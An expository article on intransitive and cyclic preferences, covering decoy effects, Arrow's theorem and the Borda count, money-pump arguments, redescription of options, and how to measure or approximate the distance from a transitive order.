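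The proof assumes that differences can take any value in some interval, so choices among a few applicants may show no intransitivity. Tversky remarks that violations might be very hard to find for someone who doesn't know the form of the functions. He also suspected that the method people use depends on how they receive the information. Voters would be more likely to score candidates as wholes in a political campaign where each candidate sets out all their views in turn. They would be more likely to compare candidates attribute by attribute if the campaign went through the issues one at a time, with every candidate speaking on each. If he is right, the same voters' preferences could be transitive in one campaign and not in the other.

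### Ignoring small differences

The last column of the table uses a cruder way of weighing differences: ignore the small ones and count the rest in full. It is the rule behind the boxes of Christmas ornaments. Klimenko gives the exact form of the result by Yew-Kwang Ng, in which a person applies a separate threshold to each criterion and adds up what is left:

- With one criterion, only indifference can fail to be transitive.
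- With two criteria whose thresholds are equal once weighted, the worst that can happen is the semi-weak pattern A ≻ B ∼ C ≻ A.
- With two criteria whose weighted thresholds differ, or with three or more criteria, strict cycles occur.

The second case works for the same reason as Tversky's condition on two attributes. If both criteria have the same threshold, the strictly preferred option always has the higher total. The total is then a one-way utility, so there are no strict cycles. The tenant choosing between flats was such a case.

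Unequal thresholds remove this protection. Tversky imagines an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. She chooses the applicant with the higher IQ if the gap exceeds 3 points, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose three applicants have IQs of 120, 123 and 126, and 6, 4 and 2 years of experience. She prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of their experience, but the third to the first because of IQ. The same cycle arises if she adds the differences in points and years at equal weight, ignoring IQ gaps of 3 points or less but counting every difference in experience. Tversky calls her rule a lexicographic semiorder, because it applies a threshold within a dictionary-style order of criteria. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2012) develops it into a general theory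 of choice, in which a person goes through a list of criteria until one separates the options by more than its threshold.

Strict cycles can occur without a sharp threshold. Klimenko also considers a person who knows each value only with some random error and discounts a difference in proportion to its unreliability. The discount shrinks smoothly as the difference grows. With two or more criteria, strict cycles still occur if some criteria are noisier than others.

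Such cycles can also arise without carefully designed options. Tversky describes a man who sets out to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. Power steering raises the price to $2,167, and the difference seems negligible. He adds a good radio for $47 and power brakes for $64, and keeps adding accessories until the car has them all and costs $2,593. He may then prefer the simplest car, because he isn't willing to pay $504 for the extras, although each one seemed worth its price. The salesman's sequence of offers hides the cycle, because nobody asks the man to compare the last car with the first.

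### A magazine subscription

*The Economist* once offered three subscriptions on its website: web only for $59, print only for $125, and print and web together, also for $125. The print-only offer looks pointless. Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan (2004), in *Extending Compromise Effect Models to Complex Buying Situations and Other Context Effects*, asked 29 MBA students to choose among all three offers and another 30 to choose between web only and the combined subscription. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014), they were the first to publish the example, and the behavioural economist Dan Ariely later made it widely known in his book *Predictably Irrational*. Ariely tested it on students at MIT's Sloan School, according to Discover's *Predictably Irrational, behavioral economics in 13 chapters*. Klimenko then repeated the test in a class of 60, giving half the students two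 offers and the other half three.

| Test | Two offers: web / print and web | Three offers: web / print and web / print only |
|---|---|---|
| Kivetz and colleagues | 57% / 43% | 28% / 72% / 0% |
| Ariely | 68% / 32% | 16% / 84% / 0% |
| Klimenko's class | 85% / 15% | 35% / 62% / 3% |

If every student had a fixed ranking of the offers, adding a third offer could only take buyers away from the first two, never bring the print-and-web offer new ones. So fixed utilities can't explain the rise, even if each student has different ones, unless the two groups happened to differ. In the 2004 test, the probability of so large a gap by chance was under 2 per cent.

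Marketing researchers call this the decoy effect or attraction effect. An option gains buyers when a similar but inferior one appears beside it. Researchers still dispute how general the effect is. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) wrote in *The Limits of Attraction* that they knew of only five studies that had found it with options less artificial than pairs of numbers, including work by Kivetz and colleagues. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect in every condition of a preregistered experiment on choices between apartments. Its size depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphs, but not on whether the layout encouraged comparison by attribute or by option, the kind of difference Tversky expected to matter.

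Klimenko explains the subscription results with a nonzero triangle sum. He rounds the prices to $60 and $120 and grades each comparison as 0 (the same), 1 (better) or 2 (clearly better). For value, he gives print a lead of 1 over web, because it is pleasant to read in an armchair with a cup of coffee. He gives print and web together a lead of 2 over either one alone. Call web A, print and web B, and print only C. The triangle sum for value is

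ρ(A,B) + ρ(B,C) + ρ(C,A) = −2 + 2 + 1 = 1.

Each option's price, by contrast, gets a rating of (150 − price)/30, which is 3 for A and 1 for both B and C. When we add value and price, A ties with B, B beats C by 2, and A beats C by 1. (Klimenko averages them instead, which only halves the strengths.) There is no strict cycle at these prices, but the triangle sum is still 1, so other prices will produce a strict cycle. Klimenko chooses $60 for web, $130 for print and web, and $80 for print only, which makes the price ratings 3, 2/3 and 7/3.

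| Comparison | Value | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web over print and web | −2 | +7/3 | +1/3 |
| Print and web over print only | +2 | −5/3 | +1/3 |
| Print only over web | +1 | −2/3 | +1/3 |

The buyer prefers web to print-and-web, print-and-web to print only, and print only to web (A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A). Klimenko gives the three totals as −1/3 and reverses the cycle, but his own grades and prices produce the signs shown here. The slip doesn't affect his point. His prices are the ones that spread the triangle sum evenly across the three comparisons.

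Lowering the lead of print and web over print only from 2 to 1 would remove the cycle. The values would then fit ratings of 1, 3 and 2, and the order at the new prices would be print only, then web, then print and web. Klimenko objects that this would misstate his preferences, since he finds print and web clearly better than print only.

Whole-number grades are too coarse to establish a cycle. Suppose his values are really ratings of 0 for web, 0.67 for print and 2.33 for both. The three differences are 0.67, 1.67 and 2.33, which round to his grades of 1, 2 and 2, so the triangle sum of 1 could come entirely from rounding. If he decides by the rounded grades, the cycle is still real. It has the same origin as Ng's, since a person who compares options approximately loses additivity even if exact values exist. But the new prices are calculated, and Klimenko's students never made choices at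 those prices.

### Average standing and the reference group

The grades leave web and print and web tied when they are the only two offers. Klimenko's explanation of the effect of the third offer is that people choose by average standing. An option's standing is its average strength against all members of a reference group, itself included at strength 0. If the group contains only the two tied offers, both stand at 0. If it contains all three, then at the original prices

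web: (0 + 1)/3 = 1/3
print and web: (0 + 2)/3 = 2/3
print only: (−1 − 2)/3 = −1.

Print and web now comes first. In general, when the reference group grows from A and B to A, B and C, the lead of A over B changes from ρ(A,B) to

ρ(A,B) − T/3.

The third option shifts the gap by a third of the triangle sum, so it makes no difference when the sum is zero. The triangle sum is also what allows a price change to create a cycle.

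Klimenko defends this way of choosing as perfectly rational. A buyer who has no idea what a magazine subscription should cost learns something from the print-only offer, namely that the publisher puts a high price on print and is adding the web edition for nothing. (Tversky, too, doubted that cycles from attribute-by-attribute comparison are necessarily irrational.)

The account predicts the direction of the effect correctly but limits its size. With only two offers, 68 per cent of Ariely's students chose web. Klimenko allows for this by giving web an initial lead of a third or half of a grade. If the lead is a third, adding the third offer puts print-and-web ahead by 1/9 of a grade. If it is half a grade, the two tie, and if it is larger, web stays ahead. With three offers, 84 per cent of Ariely's students chose print-and-web, a larger majority than web had with two. If larger majorities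 reflect stronger preferences, web's initial lead would have to be less than a fifth of a grade to match this result.

With equal weights, Klimenko's formula also fails to capture a tactic he worries about, in which a seller might raise the price of the decoy, the print-only offer, from $80 to $130 just to steer buyers towards the print-and-web offer. In the formula, raising that price improves the standing of the other two offers equally, so the gap between them stays the same. The decoy works there by being on the list, whatever its price. Unequal weights would fix this. Hasan and colleagues describe a leading model of choice, the multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator, which also adds up pairwise comparisons but gives more weight to those between similar options. The print-only offer resembles print-and-web more than it resembles web-only, so making it worse would help print-and-web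 more. Klimenko himself advises the buyer to weight the offers by market share, which would leave an offer that nobody takes with almost no influence.

Two of his propositions connect standing to transitivity. First, the gap in standing between any two options is the same in every reference group if and only if the preference is additive. Second, if every reference group gives the same order, the preference is currently transitive. The second holds because a cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A gives different orders in different reference groups. Judged against B alone, A has a positive standing and C a negative one, so A ranks above C. Judged against C alone, A has a negative standing and C stands at 0, so C ranks above A.

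If standings count only wins and losses, a reversal between two reference groups proves that there is a cycle. When the preference is transitive and A beats B, A does at least as well as B against every third option, so no choice of group can put B ahead. Under other scoring, nonadditive strengths can also cause a reversal. But counting only wins can create a cycle between teams even when the players' ranking is transitive. For example, nine players ranked from 1 to 9, with higher numbers always beating lower ones, can form three teams from the numbers on Klimenko's dice: {2, 4, 9}, {3, 5, 7} and {1, 6, 8}. The average rank in each team is 5. If everyone plays everyone on the other team, the teams form the same cycle as the dice, with each match won by five games to four. The cycle arises because a win by one place counts the same as a win by eight.

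Standing also depends on how a person uses the reference group. Klimenko returns to the manager of the burning site and assigns strengths to the rules, so that fighting the fire beats monitoring it by 1/2, monitoring beats evacuating by 1, and evacuating beats fighting by 2. The standings are 1/3 for evacuating, 1/6 for monitoring and −1/2 for fighting. If the manager takes the best of the three, he evacuates. If he first rules out the worst, fighting, and then compares the remaining two, he stays to monitor. Klimenko thinks monitoring is the right choice if nobody will be in danger once fighting is ruled out, and evacuating is right if somebody may still try to put the fire out, because the danger then remains.

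### Arrow's theorem

Average standing always yields a ranking, since it gives every option a single number, but it makes the verdict on two options depend on a third. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no rule for combining rankings can avoid such costs entirely. His theorem is about combining the rankings of individual voters. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, states its four conditions:

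1. The rule gives a ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group.
3. No single person's preferences always decide the outcome.
4. The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x against y (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

With three or more options, no rule satisfies all four.

Klimenko applies Arrow's theorem to one person with several criteria, treating each criterion as a voter. A person who can measure all the criteria in common units of satisfaction can add them up and has a utility. If she can't, she has only an order for each criterion, and the theorem applies. One response is to give up the overall ranking and decide each pair by a vote of the criteria, with slightly unequal weights to prevent ties. This satisfies the second, third and fourth conditions if there are at least three criteria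 and none outweighs the rest combined. But the vote must produce a cycle for some combination of orders, because otherwise it would satisfy all the conditions, which Arrow proved impossible. The three job applicants are an example. Y beats X on intelligence and experience, Z beats Y on intelligence and sociability, and X beats Z on experience and sociability. This is the reverse of the cycle produced by squaring the differences, because a vote counts a lead of 2 the same as a lead of 1.

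The other response is to keep the ranking and give up independence. The best-known rule that does this is the Borda count. With three candidates, each voter gives 3 points to their first choice, 2 to their second and 1 to their third. If the strength of x against y is the share of voters who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x, the Borda count ranks candidates by their average strength against all the others. Maskin gives an example in which 55 per cent of voters keep the ranking y, x, z while the other 45 per cent change their minds about z.

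| Ranking by the 45 per cent | Points per 100 voters: x | y | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, z, y | 245 | 210 | 145 | x, y, z |
| x, y, z | 245 | 255 | 100 | y, x, z |

Nobody has changed their mind about x and y, but y overtakes x.

The case for independence is that it prevents spoilers. In another of Maskin's examples, 40 per cent of voters rank three candidates Trump, Kasich, Rubio, 25 per cent rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump, and 35 per cent rank them Kasich, Trump, Rubio. If the candidate with the most first choices wins, Trump wins because Rubio splits the vote against him, even though 60 per cent of voters prefer Kasich to Trump. A seller who lists an overpriced subscription to steer buyers exploits the same failure of independence.

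Maskin argues that Arrow's condition is still too strong, because where a voter places a third option can indicate how strongly they prefer one of the other two. A voter who places z between x and y probably sees a larger gap between x and y than one who places z below both. Maskin proves that this holds on average for an observer with no prior reason to tell the three apart. His argument is close to Klimenko's defence of the subscription buyer. He therefore weakens the condition: the group's ranking of x and y may change if voters change the number of options they place between the two, but not otherwise. The weaker condition still rules out spoilers. Only the Borda count satisfies it together with continuity and a few mild requirements, such as treating all voters alike and all candidates alike. Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition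 in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite numbers of voters, replacing continuity with a requirement that small changes in voters' preferences not affect the outcome too much.

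## Whether a cycle across changed conditions is a real cycle

Three choices show a cyclic preference only if the person's preferences stay the same throughout. Someone who makes the choices on different days can complete a cycle while having a transitive ranking every day. Philosophers also dispute whether a genuine cycle is irrational, and whether an option remains the same option when its alternatives change.

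### Changing tastes

On Monday a canteen customer likes soup best, then salad, then curry. On Tuesday her ranking is salad, curry, soup, and on Wednesday it is curry, soup, salad. Each day she arrives when only two dishes are left. She takes soup over salad on Monday, salad over curry on Tuesday, and curry over soup on Wednesday.

Her choices form a strict cycle, but her preferences on any one day do not. A customer who had the cycle soup ≻ salad ≻ curry ≻ soup all week would choose the same dishes. A researcher can tell the two customers apart by asking each about all three pairs on the same day. Repeating a question from an earlier day is less reliable. On Wednesday the first customer would again take soup over salad, as she did on Monday, although on Tuesday she would have taken the salad. Pooling her preferences across the days is worse still. She prefers soup to salad on two of the three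 days, salad to curry on two, and curry to soup on two, so the pooled majorities form a cycle that she did not have on any day.

Even when two questions are asked within a minute, one is answered before the other. In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Adrian Piper considers a man who chooses F over G and then G over H. Taken literally, he has put G last and then first. We read his choices as the single ranking F, G, H because we assume that he remembers the first choice and hasn't changed his mind. We therefore have to assume stable tastes to call his preferences transitive, just as we would to call them cyclic.

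It would be unfair to drop the assumption of stable tastes only when a cycle turns up. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, objects that it begs the question to say tastes must have changed because the choices would otherwise be irrational. A claim that tastes changed needs its own evidence, such as different answers to a repeated question, or a cause that predicts the change, such as cold weather making people want soup or hunger in an animal experiment.

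### The money pump

The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is that other people can exploit them to take your money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells the first example, which Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published in 1955. A candidate holds a contract to be a full professor at $5,000, but he could instead be an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each time the extra prestige costs him only $500. But he prefers assistant to full, because the salary difference is $1,000.

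1. He pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant professorship.
2. He pays $20 to swap that for the associate professorship.
3. He pays $20 to swap that for the full professorship.

He is back where he started, $60 poorer, and the dean can begin again.

The argument has three hidden premises. The first is that the candidate's preferences stay fixed. If the canteen customer pays 20 cents on Monday to swap a salad voucher for a soup voucher, and 20 cents on Tuesday to swap it back, she also ends up with what she started with and 40 cents less, even though her preferences were transitive on both days. The second is that a strict preference is always worth some payment, however small. The third is that the candidate considers each trade as if it were the only one.

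Suppose that only the last swap costs money. If he knows all three offers in advance, he can avoid paying. He can see that once he holds the associate professorship, he will pay $20 to get the full professorship back. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave him with the full professorship less $20, and he prefers the assistant professorship to that. So he accepts the first swap and refuses the second.

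Gustafsson and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz designed a pump that works despite foresight. The dean announces three offers, to be made in order, and accepting any of them ends the dealing:

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Swap it for the associate professorship, free.
3. Swap it for the assistant professorship, free.

If the candidate refuses all three offers, he keeps the full professorship without paying anything. But he knows that he would accept the third offer, because he prefers assistant to full. The second offer is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, and he would accept it. That makes the first offer a choice between the full professorship less $20 and the associate professorship, so he pays the $20. Unlike earlier pumps of this kind, this one doesn't require him to trust his own judgement even after he has made an irrational choice, because the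 choice it leads him to make ends the dealing.

### Choosing from more than two options

Critics often say that someone with cyclic preferences can't choose when every option is available. Klimenko, who cites the economist Paul Anand's defence of intransitive preferences, replies that preferences between pairs don't determine what to choose from three. The candidate can rank the contracts by their average standing against all three. If each preference in his cycle is equally strong, the contracts tie and he can take any of them, as he could if he were indifferent.

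Klimenko's example of an employee at a fire shows how much the available options can matter. Doing nothing is illegal if the employee could call the fire service or fight the fire. But if he sets out to fight it, finds on arrival that this is too dangerous, and can no longer make the call, doing nothing becomes legal. Klimenko considers this a reasonable defence if the employee can show that he really made two separate choices.

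This reply applies to a choice among three contracts offered together. It also defeats the second pump if the candidate keeps comparing each contract with all three as the offers lapse, because he has then replaced the cycle with a fixed ranking (here a three-way tie) and has no reason to pay. If he instead drops lapsed offers from the comparison, as the employee does, only full and assistant remain at the end, so he would choose assistant and the dean would get his $20.

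### When transitivity binds

Baumann argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. In his example, Fred can have pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. Fred thinks a $2 difference in price hardly matters, but a $4 difference does.

| Comparison | Taste | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
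| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

The taste column adds up to zero, so ratings could represent Fred's tastes. The money column adds up to 0.797, because a $4 difference counts 799 times as much as a $2 difference. Baumann calls such a criterion non-linear. He holds that preferences must be transitive if they depend on one criterion or if all their criteria are linear. Fred is not irrational and should just pick a lunch, unlike a man who prefers bananas to apples, apples to peaches and peaches to bananas on taste alone, who is irrational.

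One could object that Fred should value each lunch separately and compare the totals. Baumann answers that a thing is desirable only in comparison with something else. This answer is more convincing for taste than for money, because Fred can work out that two steps of $2 cost him the same $4 as one step of $4.

In another of Klimenko's examples, a cyclic rule is the best one. A cat that wants a balanced diet chooses between two foods at each meal. If all three pairs of fish, meat and milk come up equally often, a cat with the fixed ranking fish, meat, milk eats fish two-thirds of the time, meat one-third and milk never. A cat that prefers fish to meat, meat to milk and milk to fish eats equal amounts of each. Its preferences among foods are cyclic, but they serve a transitive preference for more balanced diets.

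Baumann also has several replies to the money pump. A rational person would stop trading once they realised what was happening. The argument also assumes that people can avoid having cyclic preferences, and if Fred can't do better, he isn't irrational. Finally, pumps work just as well against intransitive indifference, which many people accept.

Refusing to trade is harder in the second pump. Turning down the first offer helps the candidate only if he also turns down the third, which he would prefer to accept. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson examines ways of sticking to a plan of refusing every offer. The candidate could act against his preference at the third offer, but Gustafsson considers that irrational, since the preference is supposed to reflect everything he cares about. The candidate could change his preferences, but he would then concede that the old ones were the problem.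 Or he could bind himself in advance, but the dean's set-up doesn't include that option.

Gustafsson and Baumann start from different principles on whether Fred can help having his preferences. Gustafsson assumes that if preferences would force someone into an irrational choice in even one possible situation, they are irrational everywhere, even if nobody ever meets such a dean. Baumann thinks rationality can't demand what a person cannot do. Gustafsson accepts the parallel with indifference and argues that intransitive indifference is irrational too, though he needs extra premises. One version of his argument assumes that making either of two tied options slightly worse always breaks the tie.

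The candidate might also avoid the pump if he cares about being exploited, and so prefers the associate professorship to "the full professorship less $20, when I could have kept it for free". Gustafsson replies that the candidate knows he won't keep the full professorship, so he should treat the lost chance as a sunk cost. He thinks caring about it for its own sake would be irrational. Gustafsson admits that this goes beyond a purely formal theory, because it restricts what people may care about. The pump is therefore much more convincing against someone who wants only a good contract and more money than against someone who also minds being exploited.

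### Redescribing the options

The candidate's last way out relies on describing an option more finely. The same method can remove any cycle. In an example by the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He explains that staying at home is cowardly when he could go mountaineering, but not when he could go to Rome. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, writes the two ways of staying at home as separate options, which gives Maurice a transitive order:

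home (instead of Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (instead of mountaineering).

The economist Amartya Sen gives a similar example. A guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. But when she chooses between the two apples, she takes the small one, because her host will get the other. Her choices form a cycle only if the description of her options leaves out politeness.

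These explanations are plausible, but the method works just as well without one. Fred could distinguish "pizza when the alternative is spaghetti" from "pizza when the alternative is saltimbocca", and do the same for the other dishes. His three choices would then involve six different options, so no two comparisons would share an option. No choices could violate transitivity, and Baumann points out that none could satisfy it either. He credits Anand with showing that the same method can also turn transitive preferences into intransitive ones.

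Broome's remedy is to count two options as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, so a difference in the available alternatives isn't enough by itself. Maurice's preferences form a cycle unless it is rational for him to care about cowardice, in which case staying at home counts as two different options. Broome also suggests letting Maurice list the two separately but requiring him to be indifferent between them unless he has a good reason not to be. Gustafsson prefers to treat outcomes as the same only when rationality requires indifference between them, because some outcomes may be so unlike each other that no preference between them is rational.

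In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome argues that his limit on redescription conflicts with the view of moderate followers of David Hume, who think that no single preference is irrational but that some combinations are. The limit makes some single preferences irrational, such as a preference between two ways of staying at home that differ in nothing worth caring about. But without a limit, transitivity excludes no combination of actual choices, so Broome concludes that the moderate position is untenable.

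Mamou replies that decision theory has always assumed a description of the options that includes whatever matters to the person, and was never meant for evaluating that description. Even so, testing for a cycle still requires finding out what matters to Maurice. The philosopher James Dreier proposed asking him to imagine "home when the alternative is Rome" as an alternative to mountaineering. If he prefers this kind of staying at home, cowardice explains his choices. Mamou objects that the explanation may lie in a different option. His character Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but she does so because going to Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home, so Rome is the option that has to be divided into two.

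Gustafsson's version of the question is easier to put into practice. We offer Maurice a choice between mountaineering and staying at home in circumstances where nobody, including Maurice, would think him a coward. If he still chooses mountaineering, and still prefers staying at home in those circumstances to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, then his preferences remain cyclic after the options are redescribed.

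### What has to stay fixed

A cycle counts as a violation of transitivity only if the person's tastes, the description of each option, and any circumstances it is rational to care about stay the same throughout. Researchers must settle the description before they know the choices, because otherwise they can always adjust it to remove a cycle. The comparisons must also be of the same kind. If someone chooses differently when offered three magazine subscriptions instead of two, that does not by itself establish a cycle between pairs.

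Choices can reasonably depend on prices. Suppose a shopper would pay $1 to have mug B instead of A, $1 to have C instead of B, and $2 to have C instead of A. At equal prices, she takes B over A and C over B. The shop then lowers the price of A by $1.20 and raises the price of C by $1.20. C now costs $2.40 more than A, so she takes A over C. Her choices form a cycle, but her preferences are additive, and she has a ranking at each set of prices. The earlier shopper, who would pay only $1 to have C instead of A, had a cycle at a single set of prices.

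The manager of the burning site has a real cycle too, at least in his regulations. The danger that triggers evacuation is part of the option to fight the fire, not a change in the conditions. The fire is the same in all three comparisons, and evacuating has the same result whether the alternative is fighting or monitoring. The cycle would disappear only if the alternative changed what evacuation achieves, for example if some staff might stay behind to fight the fire in one case but not the other.

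## How close an intransitive preference is to a transitive one

Reversing one comparison may be enough to turn a preference with a real cycle into a ranking, but some preferences are so intransitive that every ranking contradicts nearly half of their comparisons. If only the direction of each preference matters, we can measure the distance from a ranking by counting the fewest comparisons that would have to be reversed. If strengths matter too, we can find the ratings that fit them best and measure the remaining error. The two methods can put different options first.

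### Counting reversals

In a hypothetical league of 20 teams, each team beats every team below it, except that the bottom team beats the top one. All 20 teams belong to one cycle, since the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and so on to the last, which beats the first. Yet reversing that one upset, out of 190 results, restores a complete order. In 1961 Patrick Slater proposed measuring inconsistency by the smallest number of reversals that produces an order. The league scores 1. Any strict cycle of three also scores 1, but it has three nearest orders, because reversing any one of its comparisons produces a different order.

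*Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (Nishimura and Ok, 2023) defines the Kemeny distance between two relations as the number of statements "x is at least as good as y" that hold in one but not in the other. Reversing a strict preference between two options changes two such statements, so the distance between two rankings without ties is twice the number of pairs they order differently. Replacing a strict preference with a tie changes only one statement.

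Kemeny used the distance to combine votes, by choosing the ranking with the smallest total distance from the voters' own rankings. Overruling a narrow majority adds less to that total than overruling a large one. We can weight the reversals of a single person's preferences in the same way. After the price change, the shopper choosing between mugs prefers B to A by 20 cents, C to B by 20 cents, and A to C by 60 cents. The first two preferences tie for the smallest reversal, at 20 cents. Reversing the first gives the order A, C, B, and reversing the second gives B, A, C, so the best mug depends on which one we reverse.

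The same count is useful when an experimenter suspects mistakes instead of cycles. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020) study a rule that picks, from a given class of preferences, the one that contradicts the fewest observed choices. They prove that the chosen preference converges to the person's actual preference as choices accumulate, if the class is suitably restricted, the choices cover the options well, and the person is always more likely to follow the preference than to go against it. The experimenter doesn't need to know how often the person makes mistakes.

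Nishimura and Ok object that counting reversals ignores where they occur. In a ranking of five options, swapping the top two and swapping the bottom two each give a Kemeny distance of 2 from the original. But if a person always picks the best option available, the first swap changes her choice from all eight menus that contain both top options, while the second changes it only from the menu consisting of the bottom two. Nishimura and Ok therefore add up the differences in choice over all menus, which gives distances of 16 and 2. Their measure suits someone who wants to predict purchases. For a league table, where the bottom places matter as much as the top ones, the plain count seems better.

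### Why the best order is hard to find

Twenty teams can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, too many to try one by one. No known algorithm finds Slater's minimum quickly in every case, because the problem is NP-hard. An algorithm that always solved it in polynomial time (bounded by a fixed power of the number of teams) could also be used to solve, in polynomial time, every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

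If every pair has been compared, good approximations exist. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra showed in 2006 that ordering the teams by their number of wins never takes more than five times the minimum number of reversals. In 2007 Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy gave a polynomial-time scheme that comes within any fixed percentage of the minimum, such as 1 per cent, though its running time grows steeply as the percentage shrinks. Complete data help because, once we have ordered a small sample of teams, their results against any other team show roughly where it belongs. *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices* (Wakker, Bezembinder and Maas, 1995) describes another polynomial-time method, which also uses the strength or stability of each preference and works when some pairs are missing. It often, but not always, achieves Slater's minimum number of reversals.

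When some pairs have not been compared, even a rough approximation can be hard to compute. Any order keeps some share of the comparisons and its reverse keeps the rest, so one of the two keeps at least half. Guruswami, Manokaran and Raghavendra proved in 2008 that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, doing noticeably better is NP-hard. Under the same assumption, finding an order that keeps 51 per cent of the comparisons is NP-hard even when some order keeps 99 per cent. Computer scientists call the task of finding the order that keeps the most comparisons the maximum acyclic subgraph problem.

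The conjecture, made by Subhash Khot in 2002, concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of a fixed number of values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. It says that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which nearly all the constraints can be satisfied at once from puzzles in which hardly any can. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof by one of its unreleased models. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof comes with a certificate in the proof-checking language Lean. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) states that, for any chosen thresholds for "nearly all" and "hardly any", a polynomial-time algorithm converts any instance of 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem in logic, into such a puzzle.

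The 2008 result therefore no longer depends on a conjecture about puzzles. Finding the 51 per cent order is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would prove that P = NP. Whether P = NP remains open, and Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More* that none of OpenAI's October 6 results makes progress on the question.

The same release also contains a hardness proof that doesn't use the conjecture. It shows that finding the fewest options to remove so that no cycle remains is NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor. This problem can be turned into that of reversing the fewest comparisons by splitting each option into an entrance and an exit, joined by an inner arrow from entrance to exit, and making every original arrow run from an exit to an entrance. Any cycle that enters an option must use its inner arrow, so cutting inner arrows is always at least as effective as cutting others,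 and cutting one amounts to removing the option. Reversing the arrows in a smallest set of cuts also breaks every cycle. So when pairs are missing, the minimum number of reversals can't be efficiently approximated within any constant factor either, unless P = NP. This doesn't contradict the good approximations for a complete league, because splitting the options leaves most pairs uncompared.

### Splitting off the cyclic part

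Strengths make the problem easier. We can look for ratings r that minimise the sum, over all pairs, of the squared errors

(ρ(A,B) − r(A) + r(B))².

If every pair has a strength, setting the derivatives to zero gives

r(A) = (1/n) Σ ρ(A,X), summed over all n options X,

apart from a constant that we can add to every rating. The best rating of an option is its average advantage, which is Klimenko's average standing with all the options in the reference group. The differences r(A) − r(B) form the additive part of the preference, and what remains is the cyclic part, c(A,B).

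If some pairs have not been compared, an option's rating is its average advantage over the options it has been compared with, plus the average rating of those options. Cebra and Strang (2022), in *Similarity Suppresses Cyclicity*, note that this corrects for how strong those options are. The four teams whose only matches form a loop of one-goal wins get equal ratings, so their results are entirely cyclic.

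In the cyclic part, no option has a net advantage over the rest, because otherwise a higher rating for it would have reduced the errors. It follows that

Σ c(A,B) (r(A) − r(B)) = 0, summed over all pairs,

since each r(A) ends up multiplied by A's net advantage in the cyclic part, which is zero. The squares of the two parts therefore add up to the squares of the original strengths, as in Pythagoras's theorem. The cyclic share is the fraction of the total that belongs to the cyclic part. Mathematicians call the split the Helmholtz–Hodge decomposition, after a method in physics for separating a flow into a part that runs downhill and a part that circulates. Computing it requires only solving linear equations, even for large systems where finding Slater's minimum is impractical.

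In the running example, the average advantages are −2/3 for A, 0 for B and 2/3 for C. Lowering A's price by 80 cents and raising C's by 80 cents changes the averages to 0.13, 0 and −0.13.

| Comparison | Strength before | Additive | Cyclic | Strength after | Additive | Cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.20 | −0.13 | 0.33 |
| C over B | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.20 | −0.13 | 0.33 |
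| C over A | 1 | 1.33 | −0.33 | −0.60 | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Sum of squares | 3 | 2.67 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

The shopper's cyclic share rises from 1/9 to about 0.76 after the price change, although the cyclic part of her preference is still 33 cents. The share rises because the new prices cancel most of the additive part. A discount and surcharge of about 67 cents would cancel all of it and bring the share to 1, and larger ones would make the share fall again. The share therefore depends on the prices, while the cyclic part, measured in cents, is the same at any prices.

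The ratings after the price change rank the mugs A, B, C. This order contradicts two of her three choices, while either of the orders with the smallest reversal contradicts only one. The least-squares ratings reverse both 20-cent preferences because doing so fits the 60-cent preference better.

### What the cyclic share says about order

For three options, a cyclic share below one-third guarantees a transitive order. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) uses this test to show that, under certain conditions, sufficiently similar competitors will almost certainly form a hierarchy.

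To see why the test works, call the strengths around the triangle a = ρ(A,B), b = ρ(B,C) and c = ρ(C,A), with T = a + b + c. Each comparison has a cyclic part of T/3, so the cyclic share is

(T²/3) / (a² + b² + c²).

This share is at most one-third exactly when T² ≤ a² + b² + c², which simplifies to ab + bc + ca ≤ 0. In a strict cycle, a, b and c all have the same sign, so all three products are positive and the share exceeds one-third. At exactly one-third, indifference can still fail to be transitive. For instance, with strengths of 0, 0 and 1, A ties with B and B ties with C, but C beats A.

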